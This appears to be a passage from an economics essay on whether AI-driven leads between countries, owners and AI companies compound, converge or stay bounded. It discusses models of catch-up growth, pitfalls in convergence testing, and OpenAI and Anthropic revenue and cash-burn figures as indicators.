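At first the world becomes 7% richer and the poor country 11% poorer. If the world had more than about 6.2 units of capital per worker, the extra output would be large enough for the poor country to gain immediately. With less capital, it loses until owners have built more machines. A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers if they all lived in one country, but here the winners live abroad and there is no world government to tax them.

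The last column is more hopeful, but it requires savers to accept the same return as before and nothing except labour to be scarce. If production also needs scarce minerals or land, and machines are perfect substitutes for workers, all the long-run gains go to the owners of those resources. A country with copper mines might then do well while one with only workers did not. (Resource owners aren't safe either, since AI that helps producers use less oil would hurt oil exporters.)

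Korinek and Stiglitz think China may have moved far enough beyond cheap labour to be among the winners. They suggest that poorer countries tax digital sales within their borders and steer AI towards uses that assist workers, especially in farming and services. But companies in rich countries decide most of what gets invented.

Under full automation, low wages would no longer give companies a reason to move factories to a country. The future Trammell and Patel predict for families could then extend to countries. If capital earned the same return everywhere, a poor country could close the gap in capital ownership only by saving a larger share of its income than a rich country does. Suppose it has a tenth of the rich country's capital and saves 80% of its income while the rich country saves 60%. It would catch up in about 115 years with a 10% return and about 23 years with a 50% return, but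 people living near subsistence can hardly save 80% of their income.

Foreign owners might still build robot factories in poor countries to use the sunlight or minerals there. But the owners would pay no wages, so unless they paid taxes or paid for those resources, the countries' output would rise much more than their income.

### Could the largest economy outgrow the rest?

So far the poor country has fallen behind because it owns little, but its size has not mattered. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a larger economy might also grow faster *because* it is larger. He describes its output with the formula

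Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any time is k × Y(t), so an economy with twice the output grows twice as fast, which corresponds to a θ of 1. The table uses k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
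| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 : 1 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.3% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 2.7 : 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 6 : 1 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 51 : 1 |

In year 50, the formula divides by zero and the larger economy becomes infinite, so the formula can only describe the period before shortages of energy or materials slow growth. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

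He expects growth to accelerate after AGI because an economy can then turn output into more labour by building computers and robots, and the extra labour produces more output. But in the AK model, this loop alone gives every economy the same growth rate, whatever its size. A larger economy grows faster only if it also develops better technology, which other countries can copy.

The first objection Davidson considers is trade. If countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply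 to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25% share can't grow eightfold. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

The requirement of half of world output assumes that both sides are equally good at turning output into growth. A leader with a quarter of world output would still pull ahead if its AI made its k, which measures this ability, more than three times as high as everyone else's.

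The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. But the losses might be unequal. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its previous output and the rest of the world fell only to half, the two would produce the same amount. Davidson thinks a leader could also reduce its dependence gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

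### Keeping technology at home

Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of technology between countries, most seriously as an objection. It helped Japan and China catch up. Rivals can copy physical products as well as AI models, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

If the United States led in AI, its companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI is worth more when combined with them. For example, American companies would compete to sell AI services to German manufacturers, who would use them to build robots in Germany. If several companies offered equally good AI, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

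Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI systems might also try.

Automated research could make secrecy easier. Fewer people would know how the technology worked, so spies would have fewer people to bribe, and a country with much better AI might defend its computers better. Copying could also be too slow to matter. If research ran a hundred times as fast as today and foreign engineers working at human speed needed six months to reproduce a product, the leader would have made 50 years of ordinary progress by the time they finished. But with AI nearly as good as the leader's, the engineers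 could copy much faster, and copying is easier than inventing because they would have the finished product to study. So the value of secrecy depends on how good an AI other countries can use.

Even a leader that kept its secrets would eventually run out of things to discover, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, an existing lead would persist but not widen.

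### The same boost, ten years late

A poor country can fall behind even if nobody withholds anything from it. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an analysis by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that poor countries get the same increase in growth from AI as rich ones, but later. In the central scenario, automation raises growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and the increase begins ten years later in poor countries.

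The accompanying technical note, by Latham-Proença (2026), *Catch-up growth after AI*, calculates the effect of the delay. Once both the prompt and the delayed version of a poor country have the full boost, their incomes differ by a factor of

e^(boost × delay) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

This compares a poor country's income with what it would have been without the delay. Relative to rich countries, its income falls by less, a factor of about 4.4 over 25 years, because the scenario gives poor countries slightly faster growth apart from AI. Even with the delay, the note's equations imply that average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with about $108,000 without it. Coefficient Giving puts the total shortfall at $1.2 quadrillion in present value, about eleven times current annual world output.

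Low wages, which used to attract factories, are one reason automation is delayed in poorer countries. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans for machines, often lack reliable electricity, and have more physical work, which AI may take longer to automate.

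In the model, the delay lasts until machine costs have fallen far enough to offset these disadvantages. If automation is ten times less attractive in a poor country and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. If costs halved every year, the delay would be 3.3 years, and the final ratio would be 1.7:1 instead of 5:1. Faster progress in machines would therefore help poor countries catch up, provided it didn't also raise the final growth rate.

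The ratio is just as sensitive to how much work machines can do. The next table applies the note's formulas to different delays and different shares of the remaining human tasks that machines take over.

| Tasks automated | Final growth | Ratio after 5-year delay | After 10-year delay | After 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 : 1 | 1.8 : 1 | 3.1 : 1 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 : 1 | 2.7 : 1 | 7.5 : 1 |
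| 100% | 18% | 2.2 : 1 | 5 : 1 | 25 : 1 |

Other forecasts are much lower. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of about 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. A country whose growth rose from 2% to 5% ten years after another's would fall behind by a factor of only 1.35. In the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, AI adds a total of about 4% to output over ten years.

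After the 25 years, the gap between rich and poor countries depends on growth in the leading economies. If that growth stays at 18%, the gap from the delay remains at 5:1. If the boost fades, the gap closes, because poor countries are still getting the last of it after rich ones have slowed down. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Poor countries could also grow faster than rich ones while growth stayed high, but Coefficient Giving thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy instead of from expensive machines.

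The model leaves out trade and capital flows, so it doesn't include the fall in export prices that worries Korinek and Stiglitz. It also leaves out any extra demand for minerals that AI might create. Poor countries could therefore do better or worse than it suggests even if the delay is right.

The ten-year delay is partly a judgement. Latham-Proença relies on a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, in which the internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poor countries also use new technology less once they have it. An IMF analysis of activity on Windows computers found that language model use already lags substantially in poorer countries. The analysis misses people who use AI only on their phones, but it may also overstate the effect on production, since many people who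 use a chatbot don't use it for work.

The same historical study found that non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively on average as Western countries did, and that this gap had grown over two centuries even as new technologies arrived sooner. If AI follows that pattern, a poor country might never get the full boost to its growth. Suppose machines eventually took over all the remaining human tasks in rich countries but only 75% of them in poor ones. By the model's formula, rich countries would grow at 18% a year and poor ones at about 12%, and the ratio between their incomes would double every 12 years for as long as the difference in growth lasted.

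## Measurements that would tell the regimes apart

Economists who study whether poor countries catch up have a standard test that works for any gap. For each pair of leader and follower, they plot the change in the gap over a year against its size at the start of the year, and fit a straight line through the points. A slope of −0.14 means that gaps halve in about five years, and a slope of +0.07 means that they double in about ten. In the equation for Anna and Ben, the slope is θ × g − λ, so the test shows whether the loop or diffusion is stronger, but doesn't measure either separately.

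The line's intercept also matters because it measures the part of the yearly change that doesn't depend on the size of the gap, such as the effect of a lasting difference in saving.

| Slope | Intercept | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 0 | Halves about every five years |
| −0.14 | 0.10 | Settles at 0.71, a ratio of about 2:1 |
| 0 | 0.04 | Grows by 0.04 a year without limit |
| +0.07 | 0 | Doubles about every ten years |

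The third row describes the two families who earned the same return but saved 90% and 70% of their income. Someone who checked only the sign of the slope would miss the divergence between them and mistake the bounded gap in the second row for convergence.

Slopes measured over longer periods need converting to annual rates, as Mendez explains in *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*. A gap with a five-year half-life shrinks by three quarters in a decade, so the slope for the decade is −0.75. Dividing that by ten would wrongly suggest a half-life of about nine years.

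### Slope, spread and rank

A negative slope doesn't guarantee that inequality falls. Suppose many owners each lose 14% of their distance from the average every year, but luck also moves each fortune up or down by about 20%. The standard deviation of log wealth then approaches 0.39. If the owners start equal, the spread grows for years even though the slope is negative throughout. Mendez therefore calls a negative slope necessary but not sufficient for a shrinking spread.

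Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, proved that slopes of either sign are compatible with a distribution of incomes that isn't changing. The fallacy is named after Francis Galton, who noticed that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. Heights don't become more alike as a result, because other families produce new tall children. When Quah examined the distribution of countries' incomes more directly, he found that incomes tended to diverge.

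The slope and the spread can also change direction at different times. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found that poor countries had been catching up since 2000, although tests from the 1990s had shown little sign of it. Mendez, in a tutorial also called *Converging to Convergence*, dates the change in the slope to the late 1990s. The standard deviation of log income rose from 0.95 in 1960 to 1.22 in 2000, and has since fallen only to 1.17. Even at the steepest recent slope, about −0.008 a year, an income gap would take almost 90 years to halve.

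Neither measure shows whether the same parties stay ahead. If Anna and Ben swapped fortunes every year, the spread would never change, but neither would have a lasting advantage. Something similar happened between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI's share of the business spending they compete for rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it released GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report. The lead changed hands twice in less than a year. The data cover only OpenRouter's customers, so the swings across the whole market may have been smaller.

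### False convergence and false divergence

Measurement error makes gaps appear to close. Suppose researchers measure the gaps between many pairs of AI developers, and a fifth of the variance in their measurements is noise. The largest measured gaps are partly the ones that errors happened to exaggerate. A year later the errors are different, so those gaps look smaller. If the true gaps never changed, the slope is

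slope = −(variance of the noise ÷ variance of the measured gaps) = −0.2

That can be mistaken for convergence with a half-life of about three years. The difference shows up in a third measurement. The gaps that looked unusually large in the first measurement move a fifth of the way back to the average by the second and then stop, whereas real convergence would continue. Researchers can avoid this error by using the first measurement only to sort the pairs and calculating the change from the later ones.

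Correcting for other problems can worsen the bias from measurement error. *Converging to Converge?*, a reply to Kremer and colleagues, argues that their test is biased because it omits country fixed effects, which give each country its own intercept to account for lasting unmeasured differences. But in *A Monte Carlo Study of Growth Regressions*, Hauk and Wacziarg (2004) tested common methods on simulated data and found that the fixed-effects method greatly overstates the speed of convergence when the data contain errors. A simple comparison of long-run averages understated it somewhat.

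Fixed effects also change what a convergence test measures. If Ben returned to half of Anna's wealth after every piece of good or bad luck, a test that gave him his own intercept would show convergence, but only to his usual position behind her. In a dispute about whether early leads last, this result counts as a bounded gap.

Studying today's leaders creates the opposite error. Suppose 100 companies start out equal, and luck alone moves each one's size by about 20% a year. After ten years, the largest is typically almost five times the size of the median company. It has outgrown the median by about 17% a year, which looks like a compounding advantage, but its expected growth over the next decade is no higher than the others'. For a fair test, researchers have to choose the leaders at the start of the period and include those that later failed.

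The choice of measure can also reverse the result, as it did for cheap and expensive models. If the error rate of Anna's system falls from 10% to 1% and that of Ben's falls from 20% to 4%, the gap in log accuracy shrinks by 74%, while the gap in log error rate doubles.

Short series are the hardest problem to fix. If luck moves Anna's and Ben's fortunes by 20% in a typical year and the ratio stays near 2:1, five years of data give a slope with a margin of error of about ±0.36, which is too wide to distinguish a five-year half-life from a ten-year doubling time. Narrowing it to ±0.07 would take about 130 years of data on one pair, or five years on 26 unrelated pairs. AI has too few leading developers to provide 26 unrelated pairs, and those developers share suppliers, investors and customers. Estimating an intercept from a short series also biases the slope towards convergence. For example,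 a gap that wanders at random for 20 years produces an average slope of roughly −0.25.

### Fast growth without a compounding lead

The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic show why fast growth is weak evidence for divergence. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from leaked documents that Jacobs describes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. OpenAI's quarterly figures are unaudited and come from press reports of an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and in later coverage of an amended version. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the third-quarter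 figures are unaudited.

| Period | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7bn | $0.4bn | 9.6 : 1 for OpenAI |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | $4.6bn | 2.9 : 1 for OpenAI |
| April–June 2026 | About $6.7bn | $11.6bn | 1.7 : 1 for Anthropic |
| July–September 2026 | $10.0bn | $17.0bn | 1.7 : 1 for Anthropic |

In 2025, revenue rose 12-fold at Anthropic, then the smaller company, and 3.5-fold at OpenAI, so OpenAI's lead didn't compound. Anthropic later overtook OpenAI, whereas the first two rows alone would suggest that their revenues were converging towards equality. In the third quarter of 2026 both grew by nearly 50%, so the ratio hardly changed, but one quarter is too little to show that it has settled.

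Anthropic's lead is probably smaller than it appears in the table. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian comparison of the two companies, reports that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales.

Customers discovering a useful product can produce the same early growth as a compounding lead. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). No customer can sustain that growth for long. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Freedom Bunker, citing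 the Journal, attributes this to a disappointing successor to GPT-6.

Slower growth doesn't rule out compounding either. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that customers want more than its compute can supply, so a shortage of chips may be holding back sales.

A one-off boom and a compounding lead differ in what happens after the initial growth. Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal sales, and Anna releases a product that doubles hers in each of two years while Ben's stay the same. The gap between the natural logs of their sales rises to 0.69 and then to 1.39. If the boom ends there, the gap stays at 1.39. If the lead caused the growth, the gap should widen faster as it gets larger. Observers therefore need to keep measuring the gap after the new market has filled up, and to check whether Anna's growth still depends on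 her being ahead.

### Who pays for the next round

In the contest for a fixed prize, a small lead also widened only if a × m × the share of spending paid for by winnings was above one. For a company, that share is roughly the part of its spending that customers pay for. Company accounts give an estimate of it as revenue ÷ (revenue + cash burn), where cash burn is the amount by which cash spending exceeds the cash brought in.

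| OpenAI | Revenue | Cash burn | Part paid by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13bn | $8bn | 62% |
| 2026, expected | $35bn | $45bn | 44% |
| 2027, forecast | $105bn | $40bn | 72% |

The expected and forecast figures are unaudited and come from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. At 44%, a × m would have to be above 2.3 for a small lead to widen through winnings alone. The 2027 forecast is uncertain because OpenAI's projections have changed since February, when it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

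Anthropic depends much less on outside money for its current spending. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It reported a net loss of $81 billion for the same period, but $72 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because the company's rising valuation increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss was $0.7 billion.

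Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for compute, and expects about half of that to fall due before December 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year, while its annualised third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. It will have to keep growing or spend investors' money. Investors may favour whoever leads, so a low share of spending paid for by customers isn't proof of convergence.

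Another limitation is that AI companies rent much of their compute. More than half of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft ($10.6 billion out of $19.2 billion). A company can therefore appear to finance itself while its cloud provider borrows to build the data centres and takes part of the profit from AI. Finding out who is accumulating capital would require tracking who owns the chips and buildings as well as model sales.

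Renting may also favour richer companies. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure costs, and says such compute costs much more than compute under multi-year agreements. A company that can afford to commit for years gets the same chips for less, which would make θ slightly positive, though it has to keep paying if demand falls.

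### Whether more capital keeps earning

Average profits are a poor guide to whether accumulation will continue, because the next data centre may earn less than the last. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, but its adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, rose only from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore added about 6 cents of adjusted operating income, compared with an average of 19 cents per dollar in the second quarter.

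Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure also fell, from $1.82 in the first half to $1.71 in the third quarter, though still about two and a half times as high as a year earlier. Short-term compute explains part of the drop. Lower prices and contractual discounts cost the company another $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. If margins recover when cheaper capacity arrives, the drop was temporary. If competitors keep forcing prices down as everyone adds chips, that would be an early sign of the falling returns Albrecht expects.

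The economy-wide capital share is informative only once depreciation and housing are removed, because otherwise it can rise when companies replace chips more often or when rents go up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares recent values of the capital share and eleven other indicators with simulations based on data up to 2019. It counts a value above the 95th percentile of the simulations as strong evidence of economic transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence. In July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral.

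If nothing had changed, two or three of the twelve indicators should have passed the 80th percentile by chance, but six did. However, the lab centres its simulations on each indicator's 2010 level so that a trend that has lasted since then counts as evidence. The two strong indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital, have been rising since long before modern AI. These rises fit Trammell and Patel's prediction, but they would probably have looked much the same without AI.

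A more direct sign of full automation would be how quickly capital could reproduce itself without workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes fully automated production as a state in which machines can self-replicate. Trammell has discussed on Forethought's podcast how to measure progress towards it.

*The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses US data on what 398 industries buy from each other to estimate how fast the economy could grow. A $30,000 robot that worked almost around the clock would do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would take much longer to double, because the mines, steelworks and factories needed to make robots would have to grow too. If robots and AI did all the work and other technology stayed as it is today, the estimated doubling time is about a year if the economy reinvests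 everything, or two years with moderate saving.

Actual production is far from this. Capital's share of supply-chain costs is still flat in electronics, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Fast reproduction would also raise g for every owner of machines. It would separate owners from people who have only their labour, but would not by itself widen the gap between Anna and Ben.

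### Early and late adopters

The productivity gap between firms that use AI and firms that don't can overstate AI's effect, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology first. Suppose early adopters are 20% more productive than other firms in 2026, but were already 15% more productive before either group had AI. Only about 4% can then be due to AI. To see whether that advantage lasts, researchers should compare the two groups at the same number of years after adoption. If late adopters eventually gain the same 4%, the advantage from adopting early was temporary. If they gain less because early adopters have taken their customers or learned more from using AI, the advantage may be permanent.

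Sales data show how far AI has spread among large companies, but not what they have gained from it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies) each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year, compared with just over 30% of the Global 2000 (a worldwide list). It also reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Large early users spend the most, but they could be paying for experiments that don't work.

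### The indicators together

Sytsma recommends monitoring the feedbacks, not only capability milestones. The table gives readings for several links in the loop. Those for individual companies are unaudited, except the leaked OpenAI figures for 2025, whose audit status is unclear.

| Indicator | Divergence | Convergence | Bounded gap | Latest reading | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net return on AI capital as the stock grows | Stays above what savers require | Falls, most of all for the leader | Falls until the leader stops pulling away | Anthropic: 6 cents of adjusted profit per extra dollar of revenue | Costly short-term compute |
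| Capital share, net of depreciation and housing | Rises towards 100% | Falls as capital accumulates | Rises, then levels off | Overall share on its long upward trend, July 2026 | Trend older than modern AI |
| AI investment paid from AI income | High, and higher for the leader | Similar for both, or higher for the follower | Leader pays its own way; outside money supports the follower | OpenAI about 44% in 2026; Anthropic's cash flow positive in first half | Landlords who borrow to build |
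| Ownership of compute | Largest owner's share keeps rising | Ownership spreads | Shares settle | 55% of OpenAI's 2025 research spending went to Microsoft | Users rent what others own |
| Concentration of AI revenue | Same company takes a growing share | Shares even out | Ratio returns to the same level after shocks | Anthropic 1.7 : 1 over OpenAI in two successive quarters | Different accounting for cloud sales |
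| Productivity of early against late adopters | Early adopters keep pulling away | Late adopters gain as much | A constant difference remains | Adoption more common in the Fortune 500 than the Global 2000 | Better firms adopt first |
| Time for capital to reproduce itself | Falls towards a year or two, without workers | Workers remain the bottleneck | Automation stops short of some essential step | Capital's part of electronics costs flat | High profit margins can look like automation |

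The rows describe different gaps, so a measure of one can't settle a dispute about another. If rival models became equally good and cheap while the net capital share rose towards 100%, developers would converge, but the gap between owners and workers would still widen.

A lead between developers would count as divergence only if the gap widened for several years on a measure without a maximum, among leaders chosen in advance, and the leader grew faster because of its lead. Good evidence of this second condition would be that the leader's extra compute kept earning a normal return, that customers paid for most of that compute, and that the follower fell further behind even when investors offered both the same terms. A constant lag in months would not rule out divergence, because the gap in capability could still grow.

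Convergence would require the slope to stay negative in new measurements taken after the first period, and the overall spread to shrink. The follower should also be able to keep catching up without ever-larger subsidies. If the gap closed only because investors paid a weaker company to copy a stronger one, it could reopen when they stopped paying.

A bounded gap is the hardest to recognise, because a gap that is still widening may not have reached its limit yet. The best evidence would be a gap that returns to the same size after disturbances in both directions. A ratio between two companies that returned to 2:1 after rising to 3:1, and again after falling to 1.5:1, would be much more convincing than one that stayed at 2:1 for a decade with no disturbances.

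Many combinations of results would leave the question open. A company might grow very fast on investors' money, or the spread might widen while the leader kept changing. The gross capital share might rise while the net share stayed the same. The revenue figures for late 2026 also leave the question open, because the ratio between the two largest sellers reversed within a year and then held steady for only one quarter. OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 is a clear next test. To meet it, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have to average more than twice the November figure, and whether that closes the gap depends on how fast Anthropic grows in the same year.
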